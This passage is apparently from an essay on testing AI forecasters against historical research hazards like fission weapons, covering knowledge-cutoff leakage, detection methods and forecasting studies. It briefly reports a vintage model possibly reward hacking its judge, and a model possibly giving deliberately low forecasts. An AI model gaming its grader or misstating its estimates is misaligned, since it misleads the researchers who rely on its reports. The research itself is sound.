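Old books can also contain newer text. Levine and colleagues mention editorial introductions and footnotes, and Luo and colleagues had to remove library stamps, donors' names, publishers' addresses and editors' credits. Another vintage model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, still writes "Digitized by Google". That stamp is harmless, but the introduction to a modern reprint of a physics classic will probably explain what the work led to. Talkie's makers screened their corpus with a classifier that looked for anachronistic phrases in each document, but a classifier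 that judges whole documents may miss one footnote in a long book.

AI transcription sometimes inserts modern facts, which is a particular risk for physics papers. Suppose a smudge hides a word in a 1934 paper about firing neutrons at uranium. The software may fill the gap with the most probable word based on its training data, which includes ninety years of later physics.

Instruction tuning can bring in modern attitudes, such as a modern view of risk, which are harder to detect than modern facts and wouldn't be revealed by a quiz about dates. Luo and colleagues also find later social values difficult to detect, and they argue that removing references to later events isn't enough because a modern model's word choice also reflects its own period.

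### Searching as of an earlier date

Testers often let a forecaster search for documents, and search engines offer a filter that should return only pages from before a given date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked this filter on 393 forecasting questions whose answers were known. They set the cutoff to the day each question opened and fetched about 100 pages per question. On Google, 71 percent of the questions returned at least one page with major information from after that date, and 41 percent returned a page that gave away the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81 and 55 percent.

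They then had a model forecast 93 of the questions, all from 2025 and with at least one page that revealed the answer. With only clean pages, its Brier score was 0.242, about the same as with no pages (0.244) and barely better than answering 50 percent every time (0.25). With pages that strongly leaked the answer, it scored 0.108. So on these questions, nearly all of the model's apparent skill came from leakage. The effect on an average question would be smaller, because they had picked questions whose answers had leaked.

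El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways in which the later information arrived:

- Publishers update old pages. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- Sidebars show current news. An article from 2016 appeared beside a headline about a North Korean missile launch in December 2023, which answered the question.
- Some pages state the wrong date. One claimed that its last update was in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
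- An omission can be informative. A timeline of relations between the US and Iran that ran to 2025 listed no war, so the model could infer that none had happened.

All four kinds of leak would affect a hazard backtest. A publisher's web page for a paper from the 1930s often lists later articles that cite it, so a forecaster can see which papers turned out to matter. From a list of historical epidemics that includes none caused by recombinant DNA, a forecaster can infer that the fears of the 1970s did not come true. Searches with earlier cutoffs also leaked more. On Google, 46 percent of the pages returned for 2021 cutoffs contained later information, compared with 27 percent for 2025, presumably because older pages have had longer to accumulate updates.

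Even if a search returned only old pages, their order could reveal later knowledge. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently. The ranking seemed to reflect what people cared about after the pandemic, though the pages themselves may well have been old. Likewise, if someone searched for pre-1939 papers on uranium, a modern search engine might put the neutron experiments first and the papers on pottery glazes last. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking by simple word counts or with an older search model, though both would probably return less relevant results.

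Careful filtering helps a great deal. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing forecasters on past questions, includes an audit of 10,000 search results that had passed its filter. A language model flagged 137 of them, or 1.37 percent, for stating a fact from after the cutoff. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the results the model had not flagged. Even at this rate, leaks add up for a forecaster that reads widely. If leaks were independent, a model that read 50 such results would have about an even chance of meeting at least one, although the leaked fact might not be relevant to the question.

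Another solution is to have the model search a frozen collection of documents. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs*, a company's account of its own methods, describes saving 10,000 to 20,000 web pages for each question when the question is first asked. For historical hazards, such as those from 1938, a library's bound journals are already a frozen collection, so a tester could avoid the web and give the model scans of dated volumes with a simple index.

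### When the question gives away the answer

The wording and choice of questions can leak the answer even to a model that has read nothing after the cutoff. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a time traveller from 2035 who asks you to predict whether people will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller can already grade your answer, it must be yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one well-known forecasting dataset revealed their answers this way, and at least 10 percent in another.

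A hazard backtest could easily give away an answer through its deadline. Suppose a tester in 2026 asks whether a new kind of weapon will kill 100,000 people by 2038. If the model has evidence that the answer can already be scored, it can infer that the deaths have happened, because a "no" could not be confirmed until 2038. Testers can easily avoid this by using only deadlines that have passed.

Leakage through the choice of topic is harder to avoid. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could correctly answer more than 80 percent of the yes-or-no questions in one dataset that other researchers had generated from news reports. News reports mostly describe things that happened, often in detail that nobody would have thought to ask about beforehand. One question asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. The question "Will neutrons released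 by splitting uranium sustain a chain reaction?" has the same fault for a forecaster who is supposed to be in 1937, because nobody yet knew that uranium nuclei split.

The researchers who made those datasets had tried adding near-copies of each question with the opposite answer. The equivalent for hazards would be to ask an identically worded question about every chemical element, or about every topic in a journal's annual index. The tester could then run a simple classifier on the wording alone. If it can separate real hazards from control cases, the wording gives away the answer. This check doesn't correct for choosing cases because they are famous, which also affects how much the final score means.

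### How can testers detect leakage?

#### Surprise

A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so a tester can measure how much a description of an event surprises it. The usual unit is bits per byte:

bits per byte = NLL / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the sum of −ln(p) over the tokens in the description, where p is the probability the model gave each token. Dividing the sum by ln 2 converts it to bits. Dividing again by the description's length in bytes gives bits per byte, which can be compared between models that split text into different tokens. If a model gives a 100-byte sentence a probability of 2 to the power of −120, the sentence scores 1.2 bits per byte.

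Levine and colleagues measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from the *New York Times* were to talkie. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues ran a similar test with events from Wikipedia. TypewriterLM's surprise averaged 1.24 bits per byte before its cutoff and 1.60 after it, and talkie's averaged 1.14 and 1.61. Surprise stayed roughly flat across the decades for Llama 3.1, a modern model.

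These curves show that the cutoffs are broadly real. They can't rule out particular leaks, because a few hundred leaked pages would hardly change an average over thousands of events. For example, talkie's curve rises as it should even though the model contains information about the United Nations. Some of the rise may also come from unfamiliar names and words, so the curves don't measure foresight. A more useful check for fission would compare the model's surprise at true sentences about splitting uranium with its surprise at false ones of the same form.

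The same method can test the cutoffs that developers state for modern models. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and looked for the month whose versions each model predicted best. For models trained on the Pile dataset, this was March 2020, the date of the dataset's copy of Wikipedia. FalconRW's training data ran to February 2023, but the model best predicted versions from around January 2020. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gap to old pages in new web collections and imperfect removal of duplicates.

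A model's real cutoff can also be later than its stated one. GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff is October 2023, denied having information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They acknowledge that it might have guessed from earlier reports. This uncertainty about cutoffs makes no difference when a modern model is asked about 1938, but it matters for recent hazards such as mirror bacteria, where a few months could decide whether the answer was in the model's training data.

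#### Recall

Asking a vintage model directly about later events is a more specific test. Luo and colleagues built HISTORY-EVENT from 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 in Wikipedia's timelines. They dropped those whose descriptions contained a year and kept the 1,744 that a modern model could identify and date. They then asked each vintage model to describe and date each event. An answer met the relaxed standard if it gave some correct detail beyond the description, and the strict standard if it also gave the right year.

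After instruction tuning, talkie met the strict standard for none of the 1,025 events after its cutoff and the relaxed one for about nine (0.9 percent). No other model had a higher rate. But talkie met the strict standard for only 34.5 percent of the events before its cutoff, and the relaxed one for 53.3 percent, so it would probably miss many leaked events too. If it recalled leaked events as often as legitimate ones, the 0.9 percent rate would mean that about 1.7 percent of the later events were in its corpus. The same calculation gives about 3 percent for the TypewriterLM version with the most leakage. The true shares could be higher, since a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents than a legitimate one.

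Leakage tests are least informative for the weakest models. TimeCapsuleLLM, the model trained on London texts, leaked no later knowledge, but it also answered no pre-cutoff questions to the strict standard. Its clean result is therefore almost no evidence that its corpus is free of later text.

Before tuning, talkie met the strict standard for only 2.9 percent of earlier events and leaked 0.3 percent of later ones under the relaxed standard. Both figures rose after tuning, which may have added some later knowledge or only made talkie better at expressing what it already had. This test can't distinguish the two. Testers should therefore check the tuned model for leaks and not rely on results from the untuned one.

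#### Fake dates

Recall tests are of little use for a modern model with a prompted cutoff, because the tester already knows that the model has learned later facts. The tester needs to find out whether those facts affect its answers. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, gave models a few economic statistics and asked for a forecast one year ahead. In one example, they told the model that it was May 2005 and banned any knowledge from after May 2002 except the statistics provided. In a second prompt, they kept the statistics and the ban but moved the current date far beyond the model's release. A model that obeyed the ban should give the same range of forecasts for both prompts, but none of the models they tested did.

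The second version of the test moves the ban up to the date of the first forecast. It tests for a separate bias, which arises because the model knows much more about a well-documented past period than about the present. Hazard backtests probably have this bias too, because a model can draw on decades of histories that explain which papers of the 1930s mattered, but no such histories exist for this year's papers.

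Eliseev and Seleznev warn that passing their tests does not prove a model unbiased, which is particularly important for hazards. Changing the date in a prompt can expose a memorized interest rate because rates are tied to dates. But what a model has learned about fission is tied to uranium, so it could give a bomb a 40 percent chance whether the prompt is dated 1938 or 2060, and pass the test while still using later knowledge. Renaming uranium in the prompt would be a better check.

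#### Claim-by-claim audits

An audit can also look for later facts in the reasons a model gives. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) split a model's written reasoning into individual claims and searched for the date each first became public. They then measured each claim's contribution to the forecast by its Shapley value, the average change in the forecast when that claim is added, taken over every order in which the claims could be added. Their score is the share of the total contribution that came from leaked claims.

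Suppose a model answering as of 1938 gives two reasons to expect a bomb: atomic nuclei store enormous energy, and splitting uranium releases spare neutrons. The stored energy was public knowledge decades earlier, but the release of neutrons became public only in 1939. If the first reason raises the forecast by 0.1 and the second by 0.3, the leakage score is 75 percent, the share of the total increase that comes from later knowledge.

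Zhang and colleagues tested three models on 1,942 questions that had resolved before the models' cutoffs. With a simple instruction to respect the date, leakage scores were 5.2 percent for Qwen3.5, 2.7 for Kimi K2.5 and 1.0 for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding date-filtered search raised them to 13.1, 8.9 and 4.7. Zhang and colleagues also built a system that audited its own draft, searched again when it found violations and based the final forecast only on claims that passed the audit. This lowered the scores to between 0.8 and 1.8 percent, and accuracy was at most 1.5 points lower than with unaudited search.

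These audits check only what the model writes down. If knowledge of Hiroshima raises the model's probability estimate but its explanation cites only facts known in 1938, every claim passes the audit. A low leakage score is therefore better evidence that the explanation is free of later knowledge than that the forecast is.

### Why comparing scores before and after a cutoff fails

Detecting leakage is easier than measuring how much it adds to the score. A common approach is to compare a model's results on questions that resolved before its training cutoff with its results on later ones. If the model does much better on the earlier questions, people conclude that it had seen the answers.

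Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tried this on five leading models, using only questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the answers could have been in the training data. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models still did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061 in Brier score relative to human forecasters, so the usual check would have wrongly flagged them for leakage.

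A model's forecasts get worse for events further past its training cutoff, even if its training data contained none of the answers. A model trained up to December has a lot of information about the situation in January and less about the following autumn. Zhang and Stadie call this effect recency. Leakage produces the same pattern because it also depends on the cutoff date.

Zhang and Stadie also prove that no amount of such data can separate them. Let m be the model's average Brier score on questions from before the cutoff, and m₀ the score it would have had without leakage. The inflation is m₀ − m, but nobody observes m₀. They assume only that leakage doesn't worsen the score before the cutoff and is absent after it. Then m₀ could be anything from m to 1, the worst possible score, so the inflation could be anything from 0 to 1 − m. For a model that scores 0.15, it could be anywhere from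 0 to 0.85. Adding questions would make the estimate of 0.15 more precise but wouldn't narrow that range.

A model that does equally well on questions from before and after its training cutoff may still be affected by leakage, because knowledge of the outcomes could be raising its score on older questions that it would otherwise answer less well.

### How much does a partial leak help?

To estimate the effect on a single question, Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information moves the forecast part of the way from the honest value to the truth:

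P = (1 − w) × H + w × Y

Here P is the stated probability, H is the honest forecast and Y is the outcome (1 or 0). The weight w is the share of the leaked signal that the model absorbs, from 0 for none to 1 for complete memorization. The remaining error is (1 − w) times the honest error. The Brier score squares the error, so it falls from b₀ = (H − Y)² to (1 − w)² × b₀. The improvement is

b₀ − (1 − w)² × b₀ = b₀ × w(2 − w)

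Suppose an honest forecaster in 1938 would have given fission weapons a 5 percent chance. The outcome is 1, so the forecaster's score, b₀, is (0.05 − 1)², or about 0.90. A model that absorbs half of the leaked signal would give a probability of 52.5 percent, halfway between 5 and 100, and score about 0.23. Full memorization would score 0, so absorbing half the signal produces 75 percent of the gain from full memorization.

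| Share of the signal absorbed (w) | Stated probability | Brier score | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.90 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 14.5% | 0.73 | 19% |
| 0.16 | 20% | 0.64 | 29% |
| 0.3 | 33.5% | 0.44 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 0.23 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

The gain is proportional to b₀, so leakage helps most when the outcome was surprising. If an honest forecaster gives a harmless research line the same 5 percent, b₀ is only 0.0025, and even complete memorization barely changes the score. In a test with fission and nine such harmless lines, a model that absorbed half the signal on every line would improve its average score from 0.093 to 0.023. About 98 percent of that improvement would come from fission.

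This is a problem for a hazard backtest because the hazards worth including surprised people and became famous, so they appear many times in a modern model's training data. Both b₀ and w are therefore likely to be high. A few leaked cases could make a forecaster with no foresight look excellent. Adding harmless controls would do little to reveal the problem, because leakage improves the answers on those too.

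#### Does the formula hold up?

Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by deliberately leaking outcomes into a model's training data. They trained two copies of one model on the same 95 million tokens, except that the news-style documents about past forecasting questions stated the outcomes for one copy and had them removed for the other. The number of documents per question varied at random from 0 to 64.

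With no planted documents, the two copies scored about the same. With 64, the copy that had read the outcomes had a Brier score 0.063 better. This advantage rose from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions to 0.128 on the hardest. The formula predicts a rise, but it overestimated the gain on the hardest questions because the model gave the signal less weight there, with the weight falling from about 0.5 to 0.16.

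Fission would be one of those hard questions, so the 75 percent figure might be too high. But even a weight of 0.16 would raise the stated probability from 5 to 20 percent. The experiment also used at most 64 documents per question, while a modern model was probably trained on many thousands about the atomic bomb. I would guess that a model's weight for fission is close to 1 with no prompted cutoff, and that the effect of a cutoff depends on how far the instruction reduces that weight. Nobody seems to have measured this.

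The formula also assumes that leaked knowledge never pushes a forecast away from the truth. That assumption would fail if a model deliberately gave low forecasts, much as GPT-4o seemed to avoid real share prices.

### Which remedies could work for a question from the 1930s?

Zhang and Stadie offer two ways to measure the inflation. Both use outside information, because the inflation can't be detected from the scores alone, and both are designed for models and questions from the last few years.

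One method is to look for a sudden jump in error at a model's known training cutoff. Such a jump indicates leakage, because memorized answers should stop abruptly at the cutoff, whereas real ability should change gradually over time. This method showed a jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff. Four leading models, including GPT-5.5, showed no significant jump compared with models from other developers, although that comparison could have missed small effects.

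The cutoff method can't be used to test a modern model on a question from 1938. It needs questions from both sides of the training cutoff, and every question about the 1930s was settled decades before any modern model's training ended. The GPT-5.5 result also relied on about 400 questions, far more than there are famous research hazards. For a vintage model, testers could look for a jump in error around 1930 on ordinary historical questions. This might confirm that the corpus ends roughly where it should, but it wouldn't measure how much later knowledge inflates the model's score on fission.

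The other method compares the model with a clean control, a second model that has not seen the answers. The control can be less capable overall, but if neither model had seen the answers, their performance would have to change in the same way as the questions get more recent. If that holds, the difference between their actual changes is the inflation. When Zhang and Stadie used the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo as the control, the estimated inflation for one model rose to 0.055. With GPT-5, a better match, they found no significant inflation.

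Talkie is a weak control for the 1930s and would exaggerate leakage, even though it should not have seen the answers. If a modern model gives fission weapons 60 percent and talkie gives them 2 percent, the gap could come from leakage, better reasoning or eight more years of legitimate physics. The method also requires both models to answer questions about events after the modern model's cutoff, and a model with a 1930 cutoff cannot sensibly answer questions about 2026.

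Zhang and Stadie also describe a method that detects leakage but doesn't measure it. The tester asks each question in several paraphrases, averages the answers and checks whether the remaining errors follow a pattern that partial leakage would produce. Of the three methods, only this one doesn't need questions on both sides of a cutoff, so it could in principle be used for the 1930s. But it can't detect complete memorization, which is the most likely problem with the atomic bomb. It also needs many questions, including a clean set for calibration, and it failed a stability check on real data.

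The planted-leak experiment may be the most useful part of the paper for historical hazards. Zhang and Stadie point out that nobody can un-train a released model to see how it would have done without the later text. But developers can afford to train small vintage models in pairs. They could train a model on text up to 1938, copy it, and then train one copy on text from 1939 to 1946 and the other on the same text with every mention of fission and the bomb removed. The difference between their answers to the same question would show how much the later knowledge helped. It would not show how much that knowledge helps a frontier model, which was trained on far more text about the bomb and might absorb it differently.

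Without such a figure, a high answer from a modern model is hard to interpret. Suppose a model told to answer with a 1938 knowledge cutoff gives fission weapons a 60 percent chance. If it absorbed none of the leaked signal, its forecast without the leak would also be 60 percent. If it absorbed half, that forecast would be 20 percent, and if it absorbed 58 percent, about 5 percent. A low answer is more informative, because ordinary leakage can only have raised it, unless the model was answering low on purpose.

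## How well have cutoff-limited models predicted later discoveries?

So far, models whose knowledge stops at an earlier date have been fairly good at recognizing how a discovery might work but poor at predicting whether or when it will happen. Most of this evidence comes from tests of modern models on events after their training ended, because vintage models are still few and weak. Researchers did not ask a model in any of the tests below whether a discovery would do harm.

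### Could a model have discovered relativity?

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model whose knowledge stopped in 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes a procedure for a similar test, using special relativity as an example. A committee reveals which discovery the system has to make only after developers have submitted their training procedure for inspection. The system receives everything known before 1905 and the questions that puzzled physicists at the time. It succeeds if it produces ideas formally equivalent to special relativity, or a theory that contains them, and fails if its answer is incomplete or wrong, or if it gives up.

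The system may also ask for experimental results, which the testers supply if the experiment was possible at the time. Historians base the questions on what the discoverers were asking before they knew the answer, and the wording should not even suggest that an answer exists. Such wording is hard to write. For example, one sample question requires the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, which physicists accepted mainly because of relativity.

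Benrimoh and colleagues exclude chance discoveries, such as penicillin, and prefer physics and mathematics, where people can check whether two theories are equivalent. A hazard test would have to include chance discoveries, because fission came from an unexpected laboratory result, and there would be no formal way to check whether two warnings are equivalent. If a model with a 1938 cutoff had warned of radioactive poisons from uranium but not of an explosion, someone would have to decide how much credit it deserved.

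The rule on experiments would also matter a great deal in a test on fission. A model limited to knowledge from 1937 could ask what careful chemical analysis finds in uranium bombarded with neutrons. The testers would have to answer barium, which amounts to telling the model that the nucleus splits. Asking for the right experiment is a useful skill, but it differs from judging the literature available in 1937.

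A revised version of the test, published in 2026, measures only whether an AI can produce transformative science and no longer presents passing as a sign of superintelligence. Neither version reports results from a model.

Michael Hla ran a smaller test on GPT-1900, the vintage model he trained. He gave it prompts about blackbody radiation (the light that hot objects give off), the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal) and relativity, and had a modern model judge the answers. Some were partly correct. But the prompts supplied the decisive observations, so GPT-1900 only had to interpret them, while physicists in 1900 also had to work out which of many odd results mattered. The equivalent in a hazard test would be to tell a model that splitting uranium releases spare neutrons and then ask whether a bomb is possible.

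Hla himself cautioned that the model might have been repeating phrases from its training text, or might have learned to score well with the judge without solving the problem, which is known as reward hacking. Repetition is plausible because the model did no better than guessing on grade-school science when Luo and colleagues tested it.

### Predicting what happened after training ended

The broadest evidence comes from CUSP, a question set introduced in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. Its questions are about events from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and from widely read AI papers and leaderboards. The researchers tested GPT-5.4, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek R1. The table shows the results for events after each model's training cutoff.

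| Task | Best result among the six models | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Choose which of four approaches will work | 79.2% correct (GPT-5.4) | 25% by guessing |
| Say whether an advance will happen by a given date | 52.6% correct (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B) | 57.0% by always answering no |
| Propose a method | 5.04 out of 10 (GPT-5.4) | 3.3 out of 10 for how well GPT-5.4's methods matched the real ones |
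| Predict the month | Typically 4 months late (Llama 3.3) | Typically 26 months late (GPT-4o) |

For example, one yes-or-no question was whether, by December 2025, researchers would show that a certain kind of drug strengthens the pain relief of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the opioids' effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 incorrectly answered no because such a specific finding seemed improbable. It then answered yes to an altered, false version of the claim. When asked for the date of the finding, it answered November 2029 instead of December 2025.

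GPT-5.4's reasoning there was sensible, because very few of the findings one could describe in such detail appear by a given date. But CUSP draws its questions from published papers, so about 43 percent of the answers are yes, and a forecaster who didn't know this would say no too often. This explains only some of the models' errors, since they also failed to tell the real claims from the altered ones.

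Another reason to be cautious about the yes-or-no scores is that GPT-5.4 also got only about 50 percent right on events from before its cutoff, when it could have read the papers. A score near chance may therefore partly mean that the altered claims are hard to distinguish from the real ones.

The late dates are also weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they seem, because CUSP includes only events that had happened by March 2026. GPT-5.4's cutoff was August 2025, so its guesses about later events could be at most about seven months too early but many years too late. Any forecaster who was unsure about timing would appear biased toward late dates on such a list. A list of past catastrophes has the same defect, because it leaves out possible catastrophes that didn't happen.

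CUSP also includes some questions whose answers were not yet known when the models made their predictions. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of AI agents, was 79.6 percent, and the models had to say when a system would reach 83 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in May, sooner than any of them had predicted. This error may not be typical, because the first questions to resolve will tend to be those where progress was fast.

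#### Would more reading help?

For a random 500 events, the researchers let the models search the web for material from before the cutoff. Performance improved, but not by much on dates. GPT-5.4's date score, where 1 means the exact month, rose by 0.07. That gain could be too high, because El Lahib and colleagues often found later information in date-filtered search results. Unrestricted search added another 0.44, which mostly reflects how easy the answer is to find once it is online.

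On 100 AI-related events, people given the same material as GPT-4o got 73.0 percent of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 52.5 percent for GPT-4o, and 67.0 percent of the multiple-choice questions, compared with 40.0 percent. The researchers recruited the participants after many of the events had happened. They told participants to skip anything they recognized, but someone who follows AI could have absorbed the general direction of the field without recognizing a particular paper. Fischhoff's students could not ignore what they knew even when told to. GPT-4o was also one of the oldest models in the study, so the comparison is a poor guide to how people would do against current models.

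On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 erred toward yes, and most of the other models erred toward no. All of them were overconfident on these questions. In a hazard test, control cases would expose a model that habitually answers yes.

### Broad forecasts score well

CUSP tests predictions about events that somebody has already described. Predicting what researchers will do next without such a list is harder. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models read machine-learning papers up to a cutoff and propose five ideas that the field would pursue. GPT-4.1-mini then compared the ideas with papers from roughly the next four months. They repeated this for 52 topics at each of 12 monthly cutoffs, for a total of 624 rounds.

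Li and colleagues gave models a short summary of recent papers and checked whether the models' ideas matched later papers. GPT-4.1 had at least one matching idea in 75.6 percent of rounds, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, did in 94.9 percent. It would be surprising if the small model understood the field better. When they had 832 of the forecasts assessed without reference to what happened later, Qwen2.5's were broader, and a broad idea matches more papers. They couldn't establish how much of its lead came from this, and Qwen2.5 kept some of the lead under a stricter definition of a match. They also can't rule out that the models had seen the later papers in training.

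The same thing could easily happen with hazards. A warning like "This work could have dangerous applications" would match almost any disaster but be no use to a funder.

#### The astronomy backtest

Mao found a similar problem in astronomy and a partial remedy. The task was to propose research questions about the atmospheres of planets outside the solar system, using papers through 2020. GPT-4.1 then judged from later papers whether astronomers had taken up each question, whether they had answered it, and whether they had overturned the claim behind it. Each row of the table covers 125 questions.

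| Source of the questions | Taken up | Answered | Claim overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone, after reading a sample of abstracts | 96% | 15% | 0% |
| Software finds two conflicting abstracts, GPT-4.1 writes the question | 74% | 39% | 13% |
| Software finds two conflicting abstracts, a fixed template supplies the wording | 77% | 25% | 2.4% |
| Random findings in a fixed template | 73% | 11% | 0% |

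Later research touched on nearly all the questions GPT-4.1 wrote on its own but settled only 15 percent of them, not significantly more than the 11 percent for random findings. Only 5 percent of GPT-4.1's questions named a particular planet or other object. The results were much better when simple software first found a disagreement, such as one paper reporting a molecule on a planet and another failing to find it, and GPT-4.1 only worded the question.

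GPT-4.1 was trained on text up to June 2024, so it could have remembered some of the answers published after the 2020 cutoff. To check, Mao repeated the experiment with cutoffs of 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2024. For GPT-4.1 alone, later papers answered 14.7 percent of the questions with the three earlier cutoffs and 16.0 percent with the 2024 cutoff, whose later papers came out after the model's training. Memory seems to have helped little with questions this vague, although with only 50 questions per cutoff, a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. Memory could help far more with a forecast about a particular bomb or gas.

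The percentages are unreliable. Agreement among the human annotators was 0.17, barely above chance, while agreement between two leading AI models was 0.60, so checking one AI judge against another would have made the labels seem much more reliable than they are. When Mao gave the judge papers from a different question, it still labeled them as engaging with the question 20 percent of the time. The gap between 39 and 15 percent is better supported than either number because the same system scored higher under three different judges, although all three were OpenAI models.

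The study's most striking success also needs a caveat. Mao's own, more elaborate system proposed ten questions, including one about the planet HD 209458 b, where a 2017 analysis had found surprisingly little water. The question was whether the shortage was real or a product of the method, and three later analyses found that the method was responsible. But the system's first draft had assumed the shortage was real, and a human editor rephrased it before the questions were frozen. Mao acknowledges that the editors knew the later literature, and even a well-meant edit by someone with that knowledge can make a missed hazard look like a predicted one.

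The 200 questions that Mao froze in August 2026 avoid this. Four methods, including GPT-4.1 alone and the random template, each produced 50 questions from 9,133 papers. Mao published a digital fingerprint of the files, so any later change would be detectable. Scoring cannot begin until 2031.

### How many hints does a newer model need?

The models in these tests are now at least a generation old. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, on 87 popular deep-learning papers from May to September 2026. It measured how much help a model needed to arrive at each paper's central idea.

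The method resembles Twenty Questions. The model writes a multiple-choice question, such as which field the idea belongs to, and assigns a probability to each answer. A second model, which has access to the paper, picks an answer. If the first model gave that answer probability p, it counts as a hint of −log₂(p) bits, so more surprising answers count as larger hints. The game ends when a third model accepts the first model's idea as matching the paper's.

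Suppose the model needs three hints that it had given probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The hints contain 1, 2 and 3 bits of information, or 6 in total. Without a guide, the model could pick its own answers at random using the same probabilities. It would pick all three hints with probability 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64, or 2^−6. In general, a model that needs K bits of hints would reach the idea unaided with a probability of at least 2^−K. The true probability could be higher, because other series of answers might lead to the same idea.

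The three leading models needed almost the same amount of help to reach the idea, with medians of 69.9 bits for Fable 5.1, 70.4 for Opus 5 and 71.6 for Astra. The median for the open model GLM 5.3 was 102.4 bits. Needing 70 bits guarantees only about one chance in a billion trillion of reaching the idea without help. On average, Opus 5 needed about 12 bits to locate the field and about 44 to supply missing concepts. So the models needed fairly little help to find the right area but had to be given much of what made the idea new.

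Wen and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove models can't have good ideas, since each test required one particular idea out of an enormous number. A better way of asking the questions would also lower the cost. But the results may also overstate the models' ability. Wen and colleagues screened out papers that a model could recall from the title, which would miss a paper that a model had absorbed without remembering its title. Their papers also all come from deep learning, which a language model probably knows better than most sciences.

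This kind of accounting would be useful in a hazard backtest because it measures how much information a question's hints give the model. If a model considered all 92 elements up to uranium equally likely to be the dangerous one, a question that named uranium would give it log₂(92), or about 6.5 bits. Testers could measure the observations in GPT-1900's prompts the same way. Naming the subject can be fair, since a review board already knows which proposal it is considering and would tell the model. Naming it is a problem when the test includes only subjects that turned out to be dangerous, or when the test is meant to show that a model could have found the danger by searching all of science.

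### From discoveries to harms

These studies cover at most two of the four claims in a hazard judgment, those about possibility and timing. The other two claims, about harm, depend on what people do with the discovery, such as whether a government pays for a weapon or how much industry produces of a chemical. Scientific papers contain little about such decisions, so a model could become very good at predicting discoveries while still predicting their consequences poorly.

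Hazards should be easier to predict in one respect. Wen and colleagues required the idea of one particular paper, but a hazard forecaster only has to see that some route leads to disaster. For example, any of several bomb designs would have confirmed a warning about uranium. The figure of 70 bits for a typical machine-learning paper therefore doesn't mean that foreseeing fission weapons was hopeless. But a forecaster could exploit this freedom by warning about everything, as Qwen2.5 may have done with its broad ideas.

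Models seem most useful when a person or software has already narrowed the problem. GPT-5.4 chose well among four approaches but did much worse when it had to propose one, and GPT-4.1 asked better questions once software had found a conflict for it. Esvelt's experiment on mirror bacteria fits this pattern, because the same model did far better with an expert who already knew the danger. A review board might therefore learn more by asking a model to compare several specific ways a project could go wrong than by asking for a single probability of catastrophe, though someone would still have to think of the right one to include.

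Software could perhaps do some of that work. Mao's program looked for papers that contradict each other. A version for hazards might look for papers whose findings together suggest a hazard, such as one reporting that a substance builds up in the environment and another reporting that it breaks down into something harmful. This is only a suggestion, and the program would need to be tested on control cases to see how many harmless substances it picks out.

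Any such system should also have to beat a simple rule. Always answering no, for example, beat every model on CUSP's yes-or-no questions. Trehan and Chopra (2026) give another example in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, which tested preference rather than prediction. They showed eight models a machine-learning project and two possible next steps, only one of which came from the project's own researchers. The models consistently chose that one in 45.0 to 67.5 percent of cases, while a rule that picked the option with wording closer to the project description would have scored 80 percent. For hazards, the obvious rule is to call everything harmless, which would be right nearly every time but would miss every real hazard.

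Researchers could freeze hazard forecasts today, as Mao did with the astronomy questions, and so remove any doubt about leakage. They might learn within a few years whether a phenomenon is possible, long before anyone knows how much harm it does. But some of the most important forecasts would never resolve. If scientists heed the warnings about mirror bacteria, nobody will build them, and there will be no outcome against which to score forecasts of their harm.

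## Were fission weapons foreseeable from the published literature?

From about April 1939, anyone who followed the physics journals could have judged fission weapons far more likely than other research hazards. Before January 1939, the literature supported only a general worry about the energy stored in atoms, because nobody knew how to release it quickly.

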